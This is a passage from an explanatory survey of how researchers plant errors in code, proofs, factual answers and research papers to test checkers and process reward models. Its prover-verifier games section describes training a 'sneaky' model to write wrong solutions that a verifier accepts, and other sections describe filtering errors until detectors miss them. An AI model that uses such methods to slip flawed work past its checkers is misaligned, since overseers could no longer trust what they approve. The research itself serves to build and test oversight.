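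Much of the model's advantage came from seeing the tests it had to get past. Without them, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 12% of the HumanEval problems. Kiele and colleagues also ran its mutants and gave it up to two more attempts, with feedback on what had gone wrong. With these extra attempts, it succeeded on 84% of the problems without the tests and 98% with them.

A model took 7 to 12 times as long as mutmut to generate one mutant, but fewer of the model's mutants were unsuccessful. On HumanEval, OpenAI's GPT 5.1 Codex Mini took about 37 seconds per successful mutant, compared with 54 for mutmut. This comparison doesn't account for the price of using the model.

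Kiele and colleagues measured subtlety by the share of extended tests that a mutant failed. For models that had seen the basic tests, the successful mutants failed a median of roughly 10–30% and were not clearly subtler than mutmut's. The researchers did not ask people to look for the bugs, so the models' changes may still be harder for a reader to notice.

Another 65 of Gemini's mutants also passed the extended tests. One of the researchers read them and judged that 49 contained real bugs that the tests had missed. For example, the extended tests for a function that counts how often one piece of text occurs in another never include an empty piece of text.

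## How are errors planted in proofs and chains of reasoning?

A proof or worked solution is a chain of steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones. To plant an error, a researcher chooses the step where the reasoning first goes wrong, the kind of error, and whether to rewrite the later steps to match the error. The last choice rarely arises in code, because running the program works out the consequences of a bug automatically, whereas the later steps of a written argument stay the same unless someone rewrites them.

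### Reworking the later steps

Suppose the problem is to find the original side length of a square whose area grows by 33 square metres when each side is made 3 metres longer. In the solution, x is the original length. The planted error is in line 2, which expands (x + 3)² to x² + 3x + 9 instead of x² + 6x + 9.

| Line | Sound solution | Error, later lines unchanged | Error, later lines reworked |
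|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x + 3)² = x² + 33 | (x + 3)² = x² + 33 | (x + 3)² = x² + 33 |
| 2 | x² + 6x + 9 = x² + 33 | x² + 3x + 9 = x² + 33 | x² + 3x + 9 = x² + 33 |
| 3 | 6x + 9 = 33 | 6x + 9 = 33 | 3x + 9 = 33 |
| 4 | 6x = 24 | 6x = 24 | 3x = 24 |
| 5 | x = 4 | x = 4 | x = 8 |

In both altered versions, line 2 is the first error step, the earliest step that does not follow from what comes before it. If the later lines are unchanged, even a reader who has forgotten how to expand a square can see that 3x becomes 6x between lines 2 and 3, but may well blame line 3. A reader who checks only the answer will find nothing wrong, because 4 metres is correct.

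In the reworked version, lines 3 to 5 each follow from the line before, so the expansion is the only faulty step. But the answer is now wrong, and a reader can discover this by checking that a square with sides of 8 metres would grow by 11² − 8² = 57 square metres, not 33. Reworking removes a clue from the middle of the solution and adds one at the end, but the clue at the end helps the reader only if the answer is easy to check. Two of the model judges in the first section accepted more solutions with a reworked error than solutions where only the final number was wrong.

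A proof of a stated theorem is harder to rework, because its last line has to be the theorem. If the error changes that line, the proof ends with a different statement, which any reader will notice. To avoid this, the researcher can change the theorem to a false one or choose an error that doesn't change the conclusion.

### Six kinds of error

Here is a short proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The expression equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of the three is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by both 2 and 3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, it is divisible by 6.

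The table shows six ways to damage this proof. A lemma is an intermediate claim on which a proof relies.

| Type | Altered reasoning | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | n³ − n = n(n − 1)² | The right side equals n³ − 2n² + n. |
| False lemma | Any three consecutive numbers include two even ones. | 1, 2 and 3 include only one. |
| Dropped condition | Any number divisible by a and by b is divisible by ab. | 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6, but not by 24. |
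| Missing case | If n is a multiple of 3, so is the product. If n is one more than a multiple of 3, then n − 1 is a multiple of 3. So the product always is. | n may be two more than a multiple of 3. |
| Circular step | n³ − n is a multiple of 6, so it is a multiple of 3. | This assumes what the proof is meant to show. |
| Overreaching conclusion | So every multiple of 6 has the form n³ − n. | 12 does not. |

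A dropped condition, a missing case or a circular step in a proof leaves the theorem true and the other steps intact, so the researcher doesn't have to rework them. A reader can't find the error by testing the theorem on examples and has to check whether the reasoning is enough to prove it.

### Checking the first error step with a prover

Researchers often plant errors in reasoning to train or test process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of only its final answer. These models need examples in which the first wrong step is known, and paying people to label that step is expensive. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) propose building the examples in formal logic, where a program called a symbolic prover can check whether one statement follows from others.

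The software starts from a conclusion and works backwards. It picks a rule that would yield the conclusion, then rules that would yield the facts required by that first rule, and so on. The prover checks that every step follows, so the chain is sound.

The software then picks a step and an error that fits the rule used there. One chain is about an invented person called London, who studies whale sounds. Under its last rule, either London grew up near a coast or London learned to navigate by sound, but not both. Earlier steps have established that London grew up far from any coast, so London must have learned to navigate by sound. The flawed chain treats the two statements as either both true or both false, and concludes that London did not learn to navigate by sound. The software matches the error to the rule because this mistake would make no sense at a step with an "if … then" rule.

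Next, the software adds the wrong conclusion to the list of known facts, and the prover recomputes everything after it. (The error in the London chain comes at the last step, so nothing is left to recompute.) If the sound steps are s₁, s₂, … and the flawed ones are s′₁, s′₂, …, the flawed chain should meet three conditions:

- s′ₜ = sₜ for every step t before k.
- s′ₖ does not follow from the starting facts and s₁, …, sₖ₋₁.
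- Every step after k follows from the facts as s′ₖ has altered them.

The prover tests the second condition by checking whether the supposedly wrong conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. If it does, the software discards the example. Finally, both chains are turned into ordinary English with the same names and background, so they differ mainly in their reasoning.

This test does not cover four of Chi and Wang's 11 error types, which concern the structure of the argument: using a rule backwards, repeating a step, skipping a step that later ones need, and circular reasoning. These make up about a fifth of their 20,000 training examples. The conclusion in these cases may be true and may follow from the earlier steps, so the software instead checks whether the step breaks the intended order or direction.

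Some of these errors are debatable. In a chain about a baker called Monkey Buns, the sound version derives that he makes animal-shaped pastries and uses this to conclude that baking brings him joy. The flawed version omits the step about pastries, draws the same conclusion about joy, and reaches the same true ending. The missing step follows from facts already available, so a reader could fill it in and accept the argument, as readers of mathematics often do. Repeated steps, which make up 6% of the examples, are untidy but don't prove anything false.

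The errors are also less varied than the 11 types suggest, because more than half of the examples involve confusing "and", "or", "exactly one of" and "both or neither" with one another. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the range of mistakes language models make in free-form reasoning.

### What models learn from the flawed chains

Chi and Wang used the chains to train two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as process reward models. In the main test, the original model wrote eight solutions to each logic question, and the trained version chose the one whose weakest step scored highest. Across seven sets of questions, Llama's average accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 52.8% when the untrained model chose. Qwen's rose from 56.7% to 61.5%, though a Qwen model adapted to mathematics reached 61.0% without the new data.

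The comparison with a simple vote among the eight answers is less clear. Chi and Wang report an average of 57.4% for voting with Llama, but the seven scores they list average 60.9%, which would put voting ahead of their method. One of those scores is also higher than the share of questions for which any of the eight answers was right, which is impossible. Voting averaged 54.0% with Qwen, and those figures have no such problem.

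Training on logic helped a little with mathematics. Llama's score on ProcessBench, a benchmark of natural errors in mathematical solutions, rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, which is still very low.

Chi and Wang also tested larger models on 100 of their chains, each 7 to 10 steps long. They measured how often a model found the first step with an error and how often it classified individual steps correctly.

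| Model | First error step found | Individual steps classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 82.5% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% | 63.2% |

A gap between the columns would appear even if finding the first error were just ordinary step-by-step checking, so the figures don't establish their conclusion that it is more than that. To find an error at step 5, a model has to accept four sound steps and reject the fifth. If it judges each step correctly 94.1% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all five right 0.941⁵ = 74% of the time. Gemini 3.1 did somewhat better than 74%. The results do separate the models clearly, with no sign of a floor or ceiling effect across the group.

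### Rewriting solutions with a language model

Few arguments outside formal logic come in a form that a prover can check. For the rest, researchers can have a language model insert an error into a written solution and then check the result by hand. Recchia and colleagues did this for Modified TheoremQA, another of the datasets in *FindTheFlaws*. They started from TheoremQA, a collection of 800 questions in mathematics, physics, engineering, computer science and finance, of which 187 came with detailed solutions by experts. They numbered each sentence of a solution as a step. GPT-4 then wrote a corrupted version and recorded the error, its step number, the wrong answer it led to, and why it mattered.

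The researchers reviewed every solution and corrected the errors and the records where necessary. They kept 95 of the 187, discarding the others because the original solution contained mistakes or was too brief to verify, or because GPT-4 had not produced a reasonable error. In four of the 95, the corrupted solution contained a significant calculation error but still reached the right answer by coincidence. A study that checked only final answers would have labeled these four as correct.

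The recorded first errors seem fairly unambiguous. When a language model was given both versions, labeled, its description of the first error matched the record in 93% of cases, compared with 74% for GPQA Diamond Plus. The difference may be because experts revised most of GPT-4's flawed drafts in that dataset to try to make the errors subtler, but the questions also differ.

Checking planted errors by hand limits how many a team can produce. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted 73,829 errors without checking each one. They wanted a process reward model that would work in subjects such as law, biology and philosophy, so they had a small Llama model write solutions to college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. A larger Llama model then received a solution labeled as correct, chose a step, and rewrote that step to contain an error that would look natural in context.

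Their five error types are less mathematical than the six above:

- **Conflicting steps:** the step contradicts an earlier one.
- **Non-sequitur:** it brings in something irrelevant to the question.
- **Factual:** it gets a fact wrong.
- **False assumption:** it assumes something about the question that isn't so.
- **Contextual:** it misreads information in the question.

A model that chooses freely might plant the same kind of error repeatedly, so Zeng and colleagues offered it only two of the five types each time, selected at random. The model wrote only the replacement step and did not rework the rest of the solution.

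Adding these errors to the training data did not significantly improve the process reward model overall, though it seemed to help in some fields far from mathematics. Zeng and colleagues do not explain why. The training data already contained 47,163 natural errors, so the planted ones may have added little. Some of the starting solutions were also unsound. Another language model had labeled the starting solutions as correct, but the researchers checked 30 by hand and agreed with the label in only 83% of cases. If an earlier step is already wrong, the planted error isn't the first one, and a checker that points to the earlier step will look mistaken.

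### Which errors are hardest to spot

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, compared eight kinds of planted error in mathematics. They prompted GPT-4o to plant the errors in correct solutions from PRM800K, a collection in which people had judged each step of model-written solutions to competition problems. The set has 6,216 solutions, including 165 correct ones as controls, and they average 13 steps. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the set and approved over 92% of the changes. If that sample is typical, up to about 500 of the changes may be invalid.

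People and models then judged the steps. The scores below, out of 100, combine how well they recognized wrong steps and sound ones. One model column is the average for four general models from OpenAI and Google, and the other is the average for 14 process reward models.

| Planted fault | People | General models | Process reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement made with great confidence | 86.1 | 70.7 | 64.2 |
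| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 68.6 | 58.1 |
| Plain false statement | 84.8 | 72.4 | 61.5 |
| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 65.6 | 59.5 |
| Circular step | 81.7 | 62.0 | 52.9 |
| Missing condition | 81.6 | 61.6 | 54.4 |
| Rule that does not apply here | 81.3 | 70.4 | 56.3 |
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 64.6 | 50.5 |

All three groups did worse on circular steps and missing conditions than on plain false statements. The difference is about 3 points for people and 10 for the general models. This fits the idea that errors of omission are hard to see because every line on the page may be true. (Redundant steps scored low too, but they are not errors, and people may disagree about which steps are unnecessary.)

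The evidence is weaker for people than for models, because the human scores are within 6 points of one another. The errors also began at different points, with circular reasoning starting at step 5 on average and confident false statements at step 11. Some process reward models did better on later errors, so they may have struggled with circular steps partly because those steps came earlier. The general models performed about equally well at every position, so position does not explain their results.

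The combined scores on PRMBench don't show how many errors the models missed. One of the two best models, an early reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8 overall. It accepted 89% of the sound steps but recognized only half of the wrong ones. Newer models may do much better. Models trained on PRM800K have an unfair advantage because Song and colleagues built PRMBench from the same solutions, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves them out when it uses the test.

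Scores also depend on how researchers label the steps after the first error. In the reworked solution about the square, "3x + 9 = 33" follows from the previous line but is false. Chi and Wang label every step after the first error as wrong. Song and colleagues label an average of only two steps per solution as wrong, although five or six steps usually follow the first error. A checker trained on one set of labels could score worse on the other because it applies the labeling rule it learned. Asking only for the first error step avoids the problem.

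Studies of code explanations also suggest that an error is harder to find when the conclusion is right. Recchia and colleagues asked programmers to find the flaws in GPT-4's explanations of why a program was correct or faulty. The programmers' descriptions matched the recorded flaw 60% of the time when the explanation reached the wrong verdict, but only 26% of the time when the verdict was right and the reasoning was wrong. Some of that drop may be due to disagreement about what the flaw was. None of these studies compares all six types in the table above, and missing cases and overreaching conclusions remain largely untested.

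### Errors in longer proofs

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, planted errors in NaturalProofs, a collection of real mathematical proofs. They sampled short, medium and long proofs, picked a random line from each, and prompted a language model to make one change that left the line incorrect but mathematically sensible. Typical edits replaced "closed interval" with "open interval", "n = m" with "n > m", or "irrational" with "rational". They left the other lines unchanged, then asked several models to judge whether the proof was correct and, if not, to identify the altered line.

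Their accuracy fell sharply as the proofs got longer, even though a long proof might contain several lines that conflicted with the altered one, because the later lines were not revised to match it.

Accuracy also fell on long unaltered proofs, where the right response was to report no error, so missed errors don't fully explain the drop. Some of these proofs may contain real mistakes, but false alarms would produce the same pattern. If a model wrongly objects to 1% of sound lines, it will approve a sound 10-line proof 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but a sound 100-line proof only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). In an altered proof, such a model may also blame a sound line before it reaches the planted error.

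Some of the edits may not be errors. Changing "closed interval" to "open interval" leaves a proof valid if the argument works for both, and Rameshkumar and colleagues do not describe checking each altered line. Long proofs may also involve harder mathematics, so length may be only part of the difficulty. Planting the same error in a short and a long version of the same proof would separate the effect of length from that of harder mathematics.

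## How do language models write errors, and how are the easy ones filtered out?

Language models write errors faster than contractors do and, unlike fixed rules, can fit each error to the surrounding text. Many of these errors are too easy to spot, but they are cheap enough to generate that researchers can discard most of them. Researchers usually pair the model with a reference detector, which is a fixed critic or panel of critics. The model produces far more errors than the study needs, the detector looks for each one, and the researchers keep those it misses.

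### Bugs that GPT-4 planted and then missed

Recchia and colleagues used a simple version of this method for Python650, their set of 325 flawed and 325 correct programs. They took correct, human-written solutions to competition problems and prompted GPT-4 to add a subtle bug to each. They ran the altered programs on the problems' test cases and discarded any that still worked. They then asked GPT-4 whether each remaining program solved its problem, and kept 325 that it failed to recognize as flawed.

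GPT-4 missed all 325 bugs, because the researchers had selected them that way. Other checkers did much better:

| Checker | Flawed programs rejected | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 97.8% | 0.9% |
| o3-mini | 97.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.2% | 19.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.9% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.4% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 17.5% |

These figures count how often a checker rejected a faulty program, whether or not it described the bug correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 90% is less impressive because it also rejected many correct programs. The programmers had to supply an input on which a faulty program failed, so they probably examined the code more closely than a model does when it answers a single prompt. Still, the bugs were clearly subtle only for some checkers, since programmers and o3-mini, a model from early 2025, caught nearly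 all of the bugs that GPT-4 had missed.

### What a filter does to the detection rate

A single miss does not prove that an error is hard for a detector to find. An error that the detector catches 90% of the time is easy, but the detector still has a 10% chance of missing it on any one attempt.

McAleese and colleagues keep a planted bug only if the critic misses it at least once in three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each independent attempt, the bug passes this filter with probability 1 − p³, which is 27% when p = 0.9. If the critic had to miss the bug all three times, the probability would be (1 − p)³, or 0.1%.

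The table applies these rules to a pool in which half the errors have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.2.

| Rule for keeping an error | Easy errors kept | Hard errors kept | Share of pool kept | Average p of kept errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| Missed at least once in three attempts | 27% | 99% | 63% | 0.35 |
| Missed in a single attempt | 10% | 80% | 45% | 0.28 |
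| Missed in all three attempts | 0.1% | 51% | 26% | 0.20 |

If the filter keeps the errors that the detector misses in a single attempt, the detector would catch on average (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 28% of them on a second attempt. A researcher who reports the detector's score of zero from the filtering step as its ability on these errors would therefore underestimate that ability.

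Stricter rules have diminishing returns. No rule can push the average below 0.2 in this pool, because the writer produced no errors harder than that, and each added requirement also discards more of the hard errors.

Changes that are not errors pass every filtering rule, because a competent detector finds nothing wrong with them. Suppose they make up 5% of the pool and the rest is split as before. They then make up about 10% of what is left after one detection attempt, and about 17% after three. For Python650, the tests removed such changes before GPT-4 looked for the bugs, but most kinds of text have no equivalent check.

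### Errors in scientific papers

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) applied the method to whole research papers in *FLAWS*. They chose 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning because peer review makes serious natural errors less likely, and models are less likely to have seen recent papers in training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 each planted errors in all 623.

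The writer first listed a paper's main falsifiable claims. For each one, it planted an error that undermined the claim, changing several passages if necessary to keep the text consistent. The writer was told to make conceptual mistakes that the paper's authors could realistically have made. Each had to be detectable from the text alone, but subtle enough that a master's student who had not read the paper in depth would miss it. Starting from claims makes the errors matter to the paper and avoids a fixed list of error types.

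One of the papers is about reviewers who collude to be assigned one another's submissions. Conference software scores how well each reviewer matches each paper, and reviewers can raise the score by bidding for papers they want. According to the paper, colluders can be assigned up to 30% of their group's papers without common detection algorithms finding them. Gemini changed the scoring formula so that a bid adds only 0.1 to the score instead of doubling it.

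In one of the paper's datasets, the average similarity between a reviewer's work and a paper is 0.52. For such a pair, a bid originally raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52, but with Gemini's formula the score reaches only 0.36. Colluders could rarely get the papers they wanted with such a small bonus, so the reported success no longer fits the method. The new formula looks reasonable by itself, so a reader has to think about its effect on the results to see the problem.

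Each error then went through several filters. Fresh copies of the model that had written the errors did most of the filtering, without access to their earlier work except where the prompt supplied it:

- **Validity:** the model checked that the edit introduced a mistake and did not merely announce one or point out a weakness the paper already had.
- **Predicted difficulty:** with the error and its explanation in view, the model judged whether a language model reviewing the paper would find it less than about 20% of the time.
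- **Placement:** software inserted the edit, and discarded it if the passage the model claimed to be replacing did not closely match anything in the paper.
- **Search:** the model received the altered paper without the explanation. The prompt told it that someone had broken a claim and asked for up to ten suspicious passages. If one of them matched the error, the researchers discarded the error.

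Some of the altered papers then failed to compile into PDFs. The counts fell as follows:

| Stage | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Left after validity check | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Left after predicted difficulty | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Left after placement | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Left after search | 1,560 | 632 |
| Left after making PDFs | 1,287 | 468 |
| Papers with an error left | 448 | 265 |

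Xi and colleagues picked one error at random for each remaining paper, which gave 713 paper-error pairs. People checked a sample and found that most of the errors from both writers were valid.

The two models differed most when predicting how hard their errors would be to find. GPT-5 dismissed 81% of its own errors as too easy at that step, and Gemini only 16%. Both models seem to have overestimated the difficulty. When they searched for the errors they had kept as hard to find, Gemini found 47% of its own and GPT-5 found 53%. The search was easier than an ordinary review, because the prompt revealed that there was an error. Xi and colleagues did not run the search on the errors predicted to be easy, so these figures can't show whether those were actually easier to find.

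The filters also changed the mix of errors. Implementation mistakes, such as an experiment that does not match the stated method, made up 24% of GPT-5's errors after the validity check but only 6% of those in the final set. GPT-5 had classed nearly all of the implementation mistakes as too easy. A checker's score on the final set is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do on the errors GPT-5 originally wrote.

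### How well models found the errors in papers

Five models from 2025 read the PDFs and listed up to ten passages that seemed to contain the most serious errors, starting with the worst. The percentages are how often they pointed to the planted error.

| Model | First guess, all errors | Ten guesses, all errors | Ten guesses, Gemini's errors | Ten guesses, GPT-5's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 39.1% | 44.0% | 30.9% |
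| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 35.2% | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 23.4% | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 19.8% | 23.4% | 13.6% |

These scores are for models from late 2025, and newer ones may do much better. In a smaller trial with 115 errors in papers from other areas of computer science, GPT-5 again had the highest score, 46.3% with ten guesses.

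The models' scores differ partly because some models listed more passages than others. GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner typically named nine passages, and Gemini named four. A longer list could not lower a model's score, because the test included no unaltered papers and did not penalize false alarms. When only the first guess counted, all five models scored between 5% and 9%.

The scoring was also generous because it gave credit for pointing to the right passage, whatever the model thought was wrong with it. The record of an error could include passages that the edit had not changed but had made unsupported. For the collusion paper, these were five statements of how well the colluders did, so a model that doubted the paper's main result for an unrelated reason could have received credit for finding Gemini's formula.

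Filtering does not reduce a detector's score to zero. In the final test, GPT-5 found 31% of the errors it had missed during its own search, and Gemini found 23%. Chance is probably not the only reason, since the final test used a more lenient rule for matching passages and the models read PDFs instead of the source files.

Every model did worse on GPT-5's errors than on Gemini's. Xi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may write subtler errors, or that Gemini may have filtered out fewer easy ones. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-5 rejected many more of its own errors at the prediction step than Gemini did, but the data can't distinguish between the two. A researcher could test them by having each model filter the other's errors as well as its own.

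### False answers to factual questions

A question with a short answer leaves little room to hide an error in the wording. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write false answers to questions from an existing dataset. The prompt contained the question, the right answer and some background information, and described four ways to go wrong: contradicting the facts, misunderstanding the question, being too general or too specific, and drawing a conclusion that the information does not support. A length limit kept the false answer from being much longer than the true one. For example, one question asks for the political party of the man who opened an arts venue in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

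ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, using two styles of prompt, and then picked the better one. Each example in the judging prompt paired a true answer with a false one. In the real task both answers were false, so the researchers expected ChatGPT to choose the more plausible one. The same process produced false statements in conversations and false summaries, bringing the total to 30,000 planted errors.

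This filter ranks errors instead of discarding the ones a detector finds. Its advantage is that every question keeps an error, but if both candidates are easy, an easy one survives. Suppose the judge always picked the harder of two errors drawn at random from the pool in the earlier table. Both would be easy a quarter of the time, so the average p would be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375, compared with 0.28 after one attempt at detection. A real judge would do worse, because it would sometimes pick the easier error.

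Li and colleagues then showed models either the true or the false answer, chosen at random, and asked whether it was false. ChatGPT was right 62.6% of the time and Claude 2, the best of the 2023 models, was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Supplying the relevant facts helped. That makes sense for errors like "Labour Party", which are subtle because they contain no clue for a reader who doesn't know the answer. The altered formula in the collusion paper is instead subtle because spotting it requires reasoning about information on the page.

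Later datasets use several models to select examples. *MedHallu* (2025), a collection of 10,000 medical questions with false answers, uses majority votes among models to depend less on any single one. Models had particular trouble with the false answers it classes as hard, which were closer to the right ones. *BenHalluEval* (2026) selects difficult questions first. For its Bengali question-answering task, the researchers chose questions partly by having three small models try to answer them without the passage that contained the answer. GPT-5.4 then wrote the false answers. A question that is hard to answer from memory may still have a false answer that is easy to reject, especially if the checker can read the passage.

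### Dependence on the reference detector

A detector that is weak at chemistry will miss chemistry errors that any chemist would notice, and one that handles only short texts well will miss contradictions between distant pages. The filtered set will then contain a disproportionate number of such errors.

Filtering out the errors that a detector catches should put that detector, and any models that share its weaknesses, at a disadvantage if they are later tested on the errors that remain. If researchers filter errors with one company's model and then compare several companies' models, the ranking may partly reflect their choice of filter. In Python650, GPT-4 did the filtering, and GPT-4o, also made by OpenAI, caught the smallest share of the bugs, which fits this concern. But Llama, from a different company, did only a little better, and OpenAI's o3-mini did best, so GPT-4o may simply have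 been weaker at checking code.

The scores for scientific papers show no clear disadvantage for a model searching for errors that passed its own filter. If GPT-5's filter had hurt GPT-5 in particular, its score should have dropped more than other models' scores from Gemini's errors to GPT-5's. It dropped by 30%, compared with 28% for DeepSeek Reasoner, 26% for Grok 4 and 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's score dropped by 42%, so it did relatively well on the errors that had passed its own filter. Perhaps a model recognizes its own style of error more easily, which offsets the effect of the filter. Xi and colleagues' overall ranking leaves out results in which the same model wrote and searched for the errors.

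A panel of different detectors would depend less on any one model's weaknesses, though its members may still share some. If researchers keep only the errors that every member misses, the remaining errors are harder to find, but harmless changes also build up faster in the set, as they do when a single detector makes repeated attempts.

### Training a model to write convincing errors

Filtering can only select from the errors a model already writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to write wrong solutions that a detector would accept. This was part of a training method whose main aim was to make correct solutions easier to check.

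A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right. The prompt assigned the prover either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. Training rewarded the prover for solutions that the verifier scored highly, provided they were correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role.

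For each problem, the prover wrote a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtracted the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. In the sneaky role, a wrong solution with an above-average score earned the difference as its reward. A correct solution with an above-average score earned the negative of the difference, and any solution at or below the average earned −1. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 1.5, 0 and −0.5, so the average is 1. If the first is wrong and the second is correct, they earn 2 and −0.5. The other two earn −1 whether right or wrong.

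In each round, the researchers trained a verifier and then trained a prover against it until the sneaky solutions were as convincing as the correct ones. The first verifier trained on solutions from the original prover, and later verifiers trained on a mixture that included solutions from earlier rounds. Because each new verifier had trained on tricks that worked before, the sneaky prover generally needed more training each round to find a new one.

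Wrong solutions from the early rounds often contained several obvious mistakes and steps that did not follow. Those from later rounds tended to have a single local flaw, such as an equation that misstates a sentence in the problem. GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the solutions fit this description, since the average rose from round to round while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low.

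Kirchner and colleagues also had people judge sneaky solutions under a time limit. People judged a fairly high share of them correctly, but that share fell in later rounds, even though the training had used only a small verifier and no human judgments. This is encouraging but weak evidence that training against a model produces errors that are subtle for people, because the researchers warn that the experiment was a pilot with design flaws.

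As in filtering, the choice of verifier matters. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and when it was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable. When the reward prioritized being wrong over being convincing, the rounds no longer became steadily harder for the sneaky prover. The researchers suspect that its solutions had developed a distinct style, which the verifier could recognize without learning to check the mathematics.

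Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, made the sneaky role easier to learn by giving the model the right answer. The model no longer had to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid, and only had to argue for a wrong one. With small models, finding convincing wrong solutions took more training steps in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people.

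Both versions check only whether the final answer is wrong. If the answer key is right, a wrong answer means the solution contains an error, but it doesn't show where the reasoning first fails. Someone has to locate the error before researchers can use these solutions to measure whether a checker finds it.

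## How do researchers check that a planted error is real and that the edit does not give it away?

A planted error is useful only if the change makes the output wrong, the rest of the output is sound, and nothing about the edit itself points raters to it. An edit can meet one condition and fail another, so researchers need to check each one separately.

### Changes that are not errors

These two lines of Python store the larger of two whole numbers, `a` and `b`:

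```python
largest = a
if b > largest: largest = b
```

A common mutation rule replaces `>` with `>=`. In a program that finds the largest number, this affects only the case where the two compared numbers are equal, and then the program overwrites `largest` with the same number. Software testers call the edited program an equivalent mutant. It gives the same result as the original for every input, so no test can expose it.

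*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) calls equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program, a major obstacle to the use of mutation testing in industry. Testers cannot fully automate the search for them, because no procedure can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike. Engineers at Meta use a language model to look for equivalent mutants but expect some to get through, according to *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025). The ones that get through waste computing time but do not mislead the engineers, who review only tests that pass on the original program and fail on a mutant, and no test can do that with an equivalent mutant. A study of raters lacks this protection because raters see the altered output itself.

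A change can also alter what a program does without making it wrong. Suppose a program goes through a list to find the position of the largest number, comparing each number with the largest so far. If the largest number appears twice, the program returns the first position when it compares with `>` and the second when it compares with `>=`. Both versions are correct if the task didn't say which position to return, but a test that checks for the original program's answer will report a bug.

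The same thing happens in factual text when an edit produces a weaker statement that is still true. If a bridge opened in May 1932, changing "May 1932" to "1932" removes information but doesn't make the statement false. Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a list of ways to go wrong that included being too general, which can produce answers like this.

In mathematics, an edit may remove a condition that a statement doesn't need, which leaves the statement true. For example, deleting "positive" from "If n is a positive whole number, then n(n + 1) is even" introduces no error. The statement also holds for zero and negative numbers, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even.

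### Checking validity in code, proofs and facts

| Domain | Evidence that the change is an error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code | An input on which the altered program gives a wrong result | The test may demand more than the task does |
| Proofs | A counterexample, or a formal check of the step | A faulty step can lead to a true conclusion |
| Facts | A passage in a reliable source, or an expert's judgment | Sources can be wrong and experts disagree |

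Code is the easiest of the three to check, but a failing test does not always settle whether a bug is real. Recchia and colleagues used tests to confirm the bugs in Python650, then had two programmers independently judge each program. The programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label in 32 cases, and a university lecturer with a PhD in computer science made the final decision. The researchers removed two problems because the programs' output depended on which Python interpreter ran them.

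One counterexample is enough to show that a mathematical claim is false. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. To confirm that a statement is false, the system tries to prove the statement's negation and, at the same time, to build an example that meets all of the statement's conditions but contradicts its conclusion. Either result counts only if Lean accepts it.

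Failing to prove a statement is much weaker evidence that it is false, because it may just be hard to prove. A false statement can also be mistaken for one that is hard to prove. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of checking by an AI agent. The agent kept leaving the proofs unfinished and proposing new ways to structure them, until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were false.

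Counterexamples don't help when a step is circular or a case is missing, so a formal checker has to test the step rather than the conclusion. *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to evaluate written proofs, warns that a strong prover may reach the conclusion by its own route and bypass the error. For instance, the circular step in the earlier proof concludes that n³ − n is a multiple of 3, which a prover can easily establish without testing the circular argument. The Lean translation may also differ in meaning from the written step.

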